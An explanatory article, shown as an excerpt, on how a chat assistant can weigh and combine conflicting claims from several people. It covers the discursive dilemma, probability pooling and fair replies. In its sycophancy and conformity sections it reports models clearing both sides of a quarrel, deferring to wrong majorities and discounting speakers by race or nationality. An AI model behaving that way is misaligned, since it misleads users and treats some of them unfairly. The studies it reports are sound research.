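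Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant made things worse. When Arnold and colleagues tried this, the model discarded 63% to 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. The researchers had more success when they scored the model's estimates over twelve rounds and showed it whether each report had been true. In the last rounds, the gap between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations they tested.

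A speaker's nationality can also affect whether a model agrees with them. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. All four agreed less when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". The effect was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, whose agreement fell by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Many of the statements were opinions, so this doesn't directly show how the models would treat a factual claim from a person from China, such as one about opening hours.

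The evidence on dialect is also indirect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected this. Naming the dialect had a stronger effect than writing in it. The study did not test whether the models believed dialect speakers less on matters of fact. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, a named person's gender and age had only weak effects, and most models slightly preferred women and older people.

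### Whether to use a group trait that predicts accuracy

Prejudice is the easy case because it makes the assistant both unfair and less accurate. The case raised at the start is harder, because Dan is new to the chat and newcomers really have been wrong more often. They might, for example, have been right 60% of the time and longer-standing members 75%.

Using the trait may improve the answers, which would benefit Dan too, but the trait matters much less once the assistant knows something about Dan himself. Suppose the assistant counts the group's average as ten checked answers. If Dan then gets 18 of 20 questions right, his estimated reliability is (6 + 18)/30 = 0.80, compared with 0.85 for a longer-standing member with the same record. The gap between them has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5. A single answer to "How do you know?" may shrink it further.

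The averages may also be wrong. If groups check newcomers' claims more often, they will find more of the newcomers' mistakes. And if an assistant gives newcomers' claims little weight, the group will have less reason to check them, so newcomers will have fewer chances to show they are reliable.

A useful test is whether the trait explains how the person would know. Working at the museum or living across the street passes this test, and the assistant can apply the same standard to anyone. Race, gender, nationality and dialect don't explain why someone would be wrong about a museum, so the assistant shouldn't use them even if it has a statistic linking them to mistakes. Having joined recently is relevant if the question is about something the group discussed last month, since Dan wasn't there, but it doesn't affect whether he can read a notice on a door.

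## Combining claims that are logically connected

The museum's opening hours are a single fact, but the answer to one question often depends on the answers to others. Omar, Priya and Tom have made a curry for dinner, and Nina, a guest, is allergic to nuts. Suppose the curry is safe for her if it contains no nuts and they cooked it in a clean pan, and unsafe otherwise. Omar thinks both conditions hold. Priya agrees there are no nuts in it, but remembers someone frying peanuts in the pan. Tom is sure the pan was clean, but thinks the curry paste contained cashews.

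| | No nuts? | Clean pan? | Safe for Nina? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | yes | yes | yes |
| Priya | yes | no | no |
| Tom | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each friend's answers are consistent. An assistant that reports the majority view on each point will tell the group that the curry has no nuts, that the pan was clean, and that Nina can't eat it. The inconsistency is easy to miss in a chat, because the three questions may arrive an hour apart.

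Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Philosophers call the general version the discursive dilemma. The first two questions are the premises and the third is the conclusion. Each premise has majority support, but only Omar accepts both. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. If each employee rejects a different premise, each premise has majority support but everyone rejects the conclusion.

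Weighting the friends by reliability may not help, because the weighted vote gives the same three answers unless one friend outweighs the other two combined. Majority preferences among three banner colours can be circular for a similar reason. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) treats both as one problem. It treats a preference such as "green is preferable to blue" as a proposition, and transitivity as the rule that connects such propositions.

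### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that many rules besides majority voting have this problem. They assume at least two people and a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They look for a rule that turns the people's judgments into group judgments and meets six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own views meet the last three conditions in this table. |
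| Anonymity | The result stays the same if people swap views with each other. |
| Systematicity | The group's answer on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. |
| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its negation. |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation. |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts. |

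No rule meets all six conditions, as the curry example shows. Omar and Priya accept "no nuts", Omar and Tom accept "clean pan", and Priya and Tom accept "not both", so each proposition has exactly two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two people they are, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which proposition they support. A rule that meets both of these conditions must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three.

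If the assistant accepts all three claims, it contradicts itself, because the first two imply that both conditions hold and the third is "not both". If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both" in place of "not both". By deductive closure, it must then also accept "no nuts", which it has rejected.

The argument extends to larger odd groups if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. In an even group, half the people can accept "both" and the other half "not both". The rule has to treat these two claims alike, so it either contradicts itself or leaves the question open.

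The theorem guarantees that such a rule will fail for some combination of views, but that combination may be rare. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002, published in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*) calculates how often majority voting produces contradictory results. If each person is equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of views on the premises, this happens 9.4% of the time with three people and 21.6% with eleven, and the rate approaches 25% as the group grows. The rate is much lower if people who are right about one premise tend to be right about the other, as might happen if only some of them were in the kitchen. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

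### Which condition to give up

Discussion can remove the conflict without changing the rule, which amounts to giving up universal domain. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the majority's answers are consistent if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Our three friends can't line up this way. Omar would have to stand at one end, since only he thinks the curry is safe, but Priya and Tom would both have to stand next to him. If Priya realises that she was thinking of a different pan, she will agree with Omar on everything and the conflict will be gone. An assistant can encourage this by asking for reasons, though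 it shouldn't press people to agree just to make their answers fit together.

Dropping anonymity lets the group adopt all of one person's views. That makes sense if Omar cooked the meal alone and the others are guessing, but it wastes information if Priya chose the ingredients and Tom washed the pan.

Systematicity is the most natural condition to drop, because a conclusion differs from its premises. Under the premise rule, the group votes on the premises, deduces the conclusion, and judges the curry safe. Under the conclusion rule, it votes only on the conclusion and judges the curry unsafe. The conclusion rule leaves Nina without a reason, since the group hasn't decided whether the problem is the nuts or the pan. The premise rule requires agreement about which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people can disagree about this. For example, if Omar's evidence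 is that Nina ate a bowl of the same curry an hour ago and is fine, he is reasoning from the conclusion back to the premises.

The group could also take the consistent set of answers nearest to everyone's views, which breaks systematicity too. We can measure distance by counting disagreements. Omar's answers differ from Priya's on two questions and from Tom's on two, for a total of four. The totals for Priya's and Tom's answers are also four, while the total for rejecting all three propositions is five. The method therefore rules out only the option that nobody proposed and leaves a three-way tie. If the friends' views have unequal weights, it picks the most reliable friend's answers.

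Giving up completeness means leaving some questions open. With k questions, the group can avoid contradictions by accepting only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than one in k members then reject each accepted answer, so even if different people reject each one, at least one member accepts them all. Because that member's views are consistent, the group's answers are too. With three questions, the threshold is more than two thirds, so the three friends would have to be unanimous and would settle nothing. List and Pettit warn that most groups couldn't get anything done this way. But an open answer is still quite useful to Nina, because she can eat something else.

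List and Pettit find the remaining two options unattractive. A group that gives up consistency accepts contradictions. A group that gives up deductive closure can accept both premises without drawing the conclusion, but Nina would draw it for herself. A group could also change the logic. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites a proof that majority voting is consistent under some non-classical logics, but people in a chat will read "and" in the ordinary way.

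### Whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion

The premise and conclusion rules both avoid contradictions, so an assistant choosing between them should ask which is more often right. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compared the two rules' accuracy in *Democratic answers to complex questions*. Their chapter *Democracy and Argument* sets out the formulas using the example of a professor who deserves tenure only if both teaching and research are good enough.

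Suppose each of the three friends is right about each premise with probability 0.7, and all six judgments are independent. The majority is then right about a given premise with probability m = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If both premises are true, the premise rule gives the right answer only when both majorities are right. If only one is true, the rule gives the wrong answer only when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. If both are false, it gives the wrong answer only when both majorities are wrong.

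For the conclusion rule, let v be the probability that one person reaches the right conclusion. If both premises are true, the person must be right about both to reach it. If at least one is false, the person reaches the wrong conclusion only by accepting both. A majority of three is right with probability v³ + 3v²(1 − v).

| | Premise rule | v for one person | Conclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
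| Both premises true | m² = 61% | 0.7² = 0.49 | 49% |
| One premise true | 1 − m(1 − m) = 83% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 | 89% |
| Neither premise true | 1 − (1 − m)² = 95% | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 98% |

The conclusion rule does better when the curry is unsafe because it calls the curry safe less often. It also benefits when people reach the right conclusion from false beliefs. If the pan was clean but the curry contains cashews, someone who believes that the pan was dirty and that there were no nuts is wrong on both points but still correctly concludes that the curry is unsafe.

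Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also compare how often each rule gives the right answer for the right reasons, with no mistake about either premise. In this example, the premise rule does so 61% of the time and the conclusion rule 49%, whichever premises are true. The premise rule can never do worse by this standard, because if most people are right about both premises, then most people are right about each one. The reasons matter here because a dirty pan means cooking the curry again, while cashews in the paste mean buying a different paste.

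If only the conclusion matters, the two rules are almost equally good for the three friends. When each premise is as likely to be true as false, the premise rule is right 80.7% of the time and the conclusion rule 80.9%. The premise rule is more accurate once each premise is more than about 51% likely to be true beforehand.

The premise rule also becomes more accurate as the group grows. With eleven people and two true premises, it is right 85% of the time, compared with 47% for the conclusion rule. List explains that the conclusion rule gets worse with size if reliability is below √0.5, or about 0.71. Each person then accepts a true conclusion less than half the time, so a larger group is more likely to reject it.

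For Nina, wrongly calling the curry safe is the worse mistake. When exactly one premise is false, the premise rule makes this mistake 17% of the time and the conclusion rule 11%. But the conclusion rule isn't always more cautious. Suppose the friends can get home if either the train or the bus is still running that night. One friend thinks only the train is running, one thinks only the bus is, and one thinks neither is. Two of the three reject each premise, but two of the three also accept the conclusion that they can get home, so here the conclusion rule could leave them stranded.

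In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on language models. For each question, they collected 12 chains of reasoning from four small open models and merged the steps that meant the same thing. They scored each step by the share of chains that contained it and by the support for its premises, then chose the answer with the highest score. This method differs from the premise rule because the score also reflects how many chains reached the answer.

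Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote on the final answers, and it used about four times as much text. It helped more when the vote was tied, beating a random choice by 8.6 percentage points. In one tied tax question, six chains supported each answer, but the steps behind the wrong answer included a miscalculation that only two chains contained. Looking at the premises seems most useful when the conclusions are evenly split.

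### Using probabilities

The percentages for the two rules are averages over everything the friends might say. Once the friends have spoken, the assistant can calculate the probabilities from their actual answers. With even prior odds, two votes to one at a reliability of 0.7 give odds of 7 to 3, so each premise has a probability of 0.7. If the premises are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Each premise is probably true, but the curry is slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe. These probabilities are consistent, and the dilemma appears only when the assistant rounds each one to a yes or a no.

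This calculation leaves out the friends' votes on the conclusion. They deduced those votes from their views on the premises, so including them would count the same views twice.

If the friends state probabilities, the assistant can average them without creating a contradiction. The two premises allow four possibilities: both are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. A coherent person's probabilities for these add up to 1, so the averages do too. The probability of "no nuts" is the sum for the two possibilities without nuts, and averaging preserves sums, so the assistant can average the probabilities for each claim separately and still get a coherent result. If we treat the friends' yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0, the averages are 67% for "no nuts", 67% for "clean pan" and 33% for "safe", which are coherent.

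Averaging people's probabilities for a conclusion works badly when they know about different things. Suppose Priya chose the ingredients for a curry and is 95% sure they contain no nuts, while Tom washed the pan and is 95% sure it was clean. Neither knows anything about the other's premise, so each gives it 50% and puts the chance that the curry is safe at 47.5%. The average is therefore also 47.5%. But if the assistant first combines their odds on each premise, both premises come out at 95%, and the probability that the curry is safe is about 90%.

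The assistant can't fix this by giving Priya all the weight on the nuts and Tom all the weight on the pan while still averaging their conclusions. It would then report 95% for the nuts, 95% for the pan and 47.5% for the conclusion. That is incoherent, because if two claims are each 95% likely, the probability that both are true must be at least 90%. Averages are guaranteed to be coherent only if each person has the same weight on every question.

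Averaging can also connect premises that nobody thinks are connected. Suppose Omar gives each premise 90%, Tom gives each 10%, and both treat the premises as independent. Omar then puts the chance that the curry is safe at 81%, and Tom puts it at 1%. The averages are 50% for each premise and 41% for both together, but if the premises were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. If the group then learned that the pan was clean, the averaged probability of "no nuts" would rise from 50% to 82%. That would be reasonable if being right about the pan showed that Omar was the better judge of nuts, but otherwise it is a mistake.

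### How far the theorem binds an assistant

The theorem applies to rules that use only people's yes-or-no judgments and must produce a yes-or-no answer to every question. An assistant trying to find out whether the curry is safe has more freedom. It can answer with a probability, trust Priya more about the ingredients and Tom more about the pan, or ask for a photo of the label on the jar.

The assistant can also use what it knows about curry pastes. If it would give "no nuts" only a 20% chance before hearing from the friends, their two-to-one vote raises this to 37%, and the chance that the curry is safe is about 26%. The assistant has to use its knowledge as evidence, because if it cast a fourth vote on each question instead, it would be one more member of the group and the theorem would still apply.

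The theorem does constrain an assistant that has to state the group's view, for instance in minutes with one verdict per line. The assistant can't treat all the people and all the propositions alike and always produce consistent minutes. It can avoid the problem by recording the counts, because there is no contradiction if two people believe the curry is nut-free, two believe the pan is clean and only Omar believes both.

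Consistency is harder to maintain when the questions come at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If the assistant told the friends at five o'clock that the curry had no nuts, and at seven it tells them Nina shouldn't eat it, it should explain that its earlier answer was only 70% likely to be right. Ideally, it would have given the probability at five.

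### Testing a model with the dilemma

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a chat assistant contradicts itself when several people give it a discursive dilemma. The closest work concerns contradictions that models absorb in training. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) trained small language models from scratch on texts by simulated authors. The texts used an artificial language that could only state how items rank, and each author's ranking was consistent.

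The models' confidence in a sentence roughly matched the share of authors who believed it, so the models were about as inconsistent as the authors' majority views. When Betz and Richardson had the models write out what followed from a few of their beliefs and then trained them on the results, the contradictions became much less severe. They reported a similar improvement in the coherence of models' probabilities in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023). They leave open whether majority views in the training data explain the contradictions of large models. A chat assistant's situation is also different, because it can read the conflicting claims directly.

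Researchers could test this directly by giving a model many short chats like the one about the curry. They could ask about the two premises and the conclusion in separate copies of each chat and count how often the three answers contradict each other. They could then ask all three questions in one chat to see whether the model detects the conflict when its earlier answers are visible.

The test also needs a control chat with the same vote totals on each premise. Omar and Priya could accept both premises while Tom rejects both. Each premise still wins by two to one, but now the conclusion does too. A model that follows the premise rule would answer "safe" in both chats, while one that follows the conclusion rule would answer "unsafe" in the original and "safe" in the control. If the prompt states that every judgment is independent and 70% reliable, and that each premise starts at even odds,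 the correct probability of "safe" is 49% in both chats.

Some of the chats should be about something harmless, such as whether a meeting room is both unlocked and free. A model might call any disputed curry unsafe out of caution about allergies, and its answers then wouldn't show how it combines people's claims.

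## Answering the group fairly

Suppose the assistant has asked the four friends how they know. Ana, Ben and Carla all read the same web page from 2023, and Dan walked through the museum last Monday. If the assistant counts the page once, as before, it gets about an 86% chance that the museum is open. It now has to tell Ana, Ben and Carla that their claims together counted for less than Dan's.

The assistant should report each person's claim accurately. If Carla wrote "I think it's closed", the reply shouldn't make her sound certain. When the assistant explains its answer, it should say how each person knows what they claim, because Ana can check or dispute "Dan was there last Monday", whereas "Dan knows the city best" only ranks her below him. It should also tell the friends, before they buy tickets, how sure it is and what evidence would change its answer, since one of them may have that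 evidence without realising it matters.

### Equal hearing and equal weight

An assistant gives people an equal hearing if it reads every claim, asks everyone how they know, and judges their answers by the same standard. It doesn't have to give every claim the same weight. Dan's claim counts for far more than the page the other three all rely on, but the hearing was equal if Ana's claim would have counted as much with the same evidence. Developers can test this by swapping the names in a chat and changing nothing else. If the answer changes, the model is reacting to who is speaking, and someone may be suffering a credibility deficit.

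An assistant that confuses the two can fall into false balance, presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence favours one. Suppose it tells the group, "Some of you think it's open and others think it's closed, so it could go either way." This will offend nobody, but a friend who believes it will put the chance of "open" at 50%. The group needs 75% to make the trip worthwhile, so they will stay at home when the evidence supports going. "Three of you say closed and one says open" is true but also misleading, because it leaves out the shared page.

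Giving the correct numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who had only the count, and they were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

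An assistant that states "86%" and then argues both cases at equal length could have the same effect. The assistant can give the claims an equal hearing by describing each in one accurate sentence, then spend the rest of its reply explaining why the evidence favors one of them.

### Two replies to the museum chat

Here is a reply that hides the disagreement:

> Good news, the museum is open on Monday! You can go ahead and book your trains.

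This is the more probable answer, but Ana can't tell whether the assistant read her message, found new information or just repeated whoever spoke last. If Carla has a newer timetable on her phone, the reply gives her no reason to mention it. There is also a one in seven chance that all four friends will find the door locked after the assistant told them flatly that it would be open.

A better reply takes a little longer to read:

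> The museum is probably open, I'd say about 85%. Ana, Ben and Carla think it's closed, but all three got that from the same 2023 web page. Dan says it's open because he walked through it last Monday. I'm giving his visit more weight because it's recent, but it doesn't show whether the museum opens on public holidays. Is this Monday one? If so, or if there's a newer timetable, my answer could change. I'd phone the museum, if you can, before buying non-refundable tickets.

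Everyone can now see which part of the reasoning they could dispute. Ana might reply that the museum updated the page in May, or Dan might remember that he was there for a private event. The assistant has sided with Dan without praising him for being right or telling the other three that they were foolish to trust a web page.

In a work channel, it may be kinder for the assistant to cite the evidence without naming the person it contradicts. If Ruth got the banner deadline wrong, for example, the assistant could write, "The print shop told Jonas this morning that it needs the file by Wednesday, but the plan here is based on Friday." That gives Ruth everything she needs to correct the plan without announcing her mistake to her team.

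### When to check before answering

The assistant could also look the answer up or ask someone before it commits itself. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the museum is open, w the cost of a wasted trip and m the cost of missing a Monday when it was open. If the friends go, they lose (1 − p)w on average, and if they stay at home, they lose pm. They will choose the smaller loss, so a check that settles the matter is worth

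min(pm, (1 − p)w).

Suppose a wasted trip would cost the group €210 and a missed Monday €70, the same three-to-one ratio as before.

| Probability of "open" | Better choice without checking | Value of a conclusive check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay at home | €35 |
| 75% | Either | €52.50 |
| 86% | Go | about €30 |
| 99% | Go | about €2 |

Checking is most valuable when the friends are 75% sure about the museum, because that is when they are undecided about going, even though they would be less certain about the museum at 50%. At 86%, a web search is worth running because it takes almost no effort. A phone call has to wait until the museum opens, so if the train fare will rise by €40 overnight, the friends should buy their tickets tonight and accept the risk.

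With Nina's allergy, the difference between the harm of a mistake and the effort of checking is much greater. Even if the assistant were 99% sure that the curry contained no nuts, someone should read the label on the jar before she eats, because a mistake could put her in hospital and reading the label takes ten seconds.

Asking the group is also a kind of check, though people may not know or think to say. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how much the question can matter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had to help choose between two landing zones, Alpha and Bravo, for a pilot, and leaned toward Bravo. It asked its two teammates whether they had any updates or concerns, and the ground liaison replied that they seemed to have the full picture. Argon then asked the liaison directly for any private notes about the runway or obstacles. The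 liaison passed on a report that a flood had covered a third of Bravo's runway, and the team switched to Alpha.

Argon passed all six runs of this test. One transcript isn't enough to show that the more specific wording made the difference, since asking twice might have worked. Still, it is clearer to Dan what he is being asked with "Dan, was last Monday a normal opening day?" than with "Does anyone have anything to add?"

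### Models as judges of questions without a consensus

Some disagreements have no factual answer. If Mei and Ruth disagree about whether green is nicer than blue, a fair assistant should say that this is up to the group. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay neutral on such questions in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two defensible answers. The questions ranged from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The researchers gave them to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

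Each model had several roles. When answering a question, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it either compared an argument for each side and could declare a tie, or scored the two arguments separately, with equal scores counted as neutral. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked the winner or declared a tie.

The models were generally most neutral when they answered questions themselves. On every set of questions, all of them took sides much more often when they compared two arguments side by side. Debate usually made them less neutral as well. Changing which models debated hardly affected how often the judge declared a tie, so the tie rate seems to depend more on the judge than on the arguments.

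When two people ask an assistant to settle their argument, it is in much the same position as the judge comparing two arguments. A developer who has only checked that the model gives balanced answers to one person may therefore be surprised when it sides with one person in a group. It helps to tell the model that it may decline to choose. In a preliminary test without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers.

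Radharapu and colleagues also noticed that judges scoring the arguments separately paid more attention to how well someone had argued than to which side they were on. This is reasonable for marking an essay, but in a chat it could favour whoever writes the most polished messages.

Neutrality isn't always the right goal. Radharapu and colleagues point out that a developer may want the model to take a position even when people disagree, such as on whether drinking alcohol is legal in the user's country.

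### When each side asks separately

People who disagree in a group may also take the dispute to the assistant one at a time. Suppose Ana and Dan fall out over who should have checked the opening hours, and each describes the quarrel to the assistant in private. If it tells both that they did nothing wrong, neither will know that the other was told the same thing until they compare its answers.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. In every post, the readers had sided with the writer. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, then asked 11 models to judge each version separately. They called it moral sycophancy when a model cleared both narrators.

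On average, the models cleared both sides of blame in 48% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 15%, compared with 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. These rates are for one-word verdicts. In longer replies, GPT-5 accepted both narrators' way of describing the situation 81% of the time, so a model can be fairly consistent about who is to blame and still leave each person's version of events unchallenged.

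Some of this may be credulity rather than flattery. The model reads only one account at a time, and people describing their own quarrels tend to leave out the worst parts. A model that accepted every account would often clear both people in a quarrel. Either way, the result for Ana and Dan is the same, and so is the remedy. The assistant should say that it has heard only one side and ask what the other person would say.

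The rate also depends on how people access the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of these pairs on four newer models in the consumer apps and through the API, the interface that developers and most researchers use. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in its app than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43% in the app. Klem and Peters couldn't determine which features of the apps caused these differences, but a company that puts an assistant in a group chat should test the finished product.

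Reasoning before answering may help. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first.

Telling both people that they are right can make a quarrel harder to end. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the research, people are less likely to take responsibility and apologise after a model affirms their actions. Ana and Dan would each return to the group chat with more confidence and less reason to give way.

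### Statements that a divided group accepts

An assistant can also look for a statement that everyone will endorse. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through free and reasoned discussion.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a statement, which the members then criticise in writing. The system uses these criticisms to draft new statements, and the members vote on them.

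Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were less divided after the process than before. The successful statements kept to the majority's position but included the minority's objections.

This method works better for choosing the banner's colour than for finding out when the museum opens, because the machine selects the statement that people will endorse and doesn't check facts. The friends might all sign "opening hours can vary, so it's best to be flexible" and still not know whether to buy train tickets. If Dan is right and outnumbered, a statement that reflects the majority's position will be wrong.

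Later work focuses more on people whom a group overlooks. *The Empty Chair*, by Suyash Fulay and Deb Roy (2025), uses language models to raise missing perspectives in policy discussions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examines how a model can support a dissenter in a group with unequal power, either by supplying counterarguments or by mediating. An intern who disagrees with a director about a deadline might benefit from either.

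### How the assistant's talking affects the group

A fair and accurate assistant can still harm a group by talking too much. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine had teams of students discuss for 18 minutes whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. Seventeen teams had three students. The other 16 had two students and a chatbot, which ran on Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model and played a team member called Clever Lamarr.

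The chatbot talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its teams, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), an account of the paper. Its messages also contained less new information than the students' did. The students in these teams responded less to others' messages, averaging 0.065 on a measure of responsiveness, compared with 0.098 in the all-human teams. They also felt that influence was shared less equally, and they rated their sense of belonging lower, at an average of 4.58 compared with 5.27, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gap in how the students interacted was there from the start and didn't grow during the session.

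Students also felt less valued in teams where the chatbot took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52 across 16 teams). This doesn't establish that the chatbot's talking caused the feeling, because the researchers never varied how much it talked, as Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. The teams with a chatbot also had two humans instead of three, which could by itself change how people interact. The study also had no strong measure of whether the teams made good decisions.

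The chatbot's manner may matter, as well as its share of the conversation. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment with 905 people in groups of three. An AI member with a contrarian persona made people feel less safe to speak up and lowered the quality of discussion, while a supportive persona improved the discussion. An assistant that sides with Dan has a reason to disagree with the others, so it isn't contrarian in this sense, but they may not see the difference unless it gives the reason.

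In a later study, *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions and limited their AI teammate to about 30% of the turns. In some teams it challenged quick agreement, and in the rest it invited quieter members to contribute. Students always rated the inviting version as less helpful. But the teams that had it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end, so an assistant that people find less helpful may still be better for their teamwork.

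The friends' assistant has an easier job than a teammate, because it can answer once when someone asks and then keep quiet. Its question about the public holiday also gives the friends something to settle among themselves. It is still uncertain whether such restraint would have spared the students in the rescue experiment, because the five-week study had no all-human teams for comparison.

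## Testing whether the assistant follows the majority

Developers have to test an assistant on many questions with known answers to find out whether it weighs people's claims or only counts them. The usual test adapts Asch's experiment, with a language model as the participant and scripted messages in place of Asch's helpers.

### How to run the test

1. Ask the model each question alone, in a new conversation.
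2. Keep only the questions it answers correctly.
3. For each of these, pick one wrong answer and write a group chat in which everyone gives it.
4. Show the model the chat and the question in another new conversation, and count how often it gives the group's answer.
5. Ask the same questions again without the chat, and count how often it gives that wrong answer anyway.

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly on its own. After reading the chat, it gives the group's wrong answer to 30 of those 150, or 20%. When asked again without the chat, it gives the same wrong answer to 6, or 4%. The group's influence therefore accounts for 16 of the 20 percentage points. Asking again without the chat is necessary because a model's output is usually partly random, and some of the 150 correct answers were lucky guesses. The next section describes a further control, which puts the wrong answer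 in the prompt without attributing it to anyone.

Developers should then add speakers to see whether the model responds to the size of the majority, and have one speaker give the right answer to see whether the model follows the group only when it is unanimous. Putting that speaker last in half of the chats helps distinguish a model that follows the majority from one that copies the last message.

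A model should sometimes adopt the majority's answer, so the best conformity score isn't always zero. If seven independent people are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their agreement multiplies the odds for their answer by 1.5⁷, or about 17. A model that was 90% sure of the other answer should then switch, although the test would count this as conformity. The results are easiest to interpret when the model is almost certain of the right answer or has good reason to doubt the group.

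### How often people follow a wrong majority

Asch's participants gave the group's wrong answer on about 32% of the rounds in which the group was wrong. The rate fell to about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) uses these figures as a baseline for language models. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present such findings, notes that about 75% of the participants went along with the group at least once, but that about 68% of the answers were independent.

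How often people conform varies with time and place. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people are more willing to put a group's goals before their own. Bond and Smith also point out that the 95% confidence interval for one of Asch's error rates was about 10 percentage points either way, so even an exact replication could produce quite a different rate.

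Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 people, each of whom sat with five helpers. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when the researchers paid for correct answers. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed. The groups in these experiments were usually strangers, and friends may have more influence. Bond and Smith cite a Japanese study in which conformity was much higher when the majority were the participant's friends.

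We can compare a model with these people only if its task is as easy for the model as the lines were for them. When Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs, their two smallest models, answering without a group, picked the right line only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When a model's accuracy is that close to chance, it is reasonable for it to use others' answers.

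### Larger groups and groups with a history

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark for whether language models follow the majority. Eleven models answered its 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions both alone and after six other agents had all given the same answer. In some versions, the model first saw the agents answer several earlier questions, either all correctly or all incorrectly.

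The table gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly in the group.

| Model | Group is wrong | Group was right before and is now wrong | Group was wrong before and is now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |

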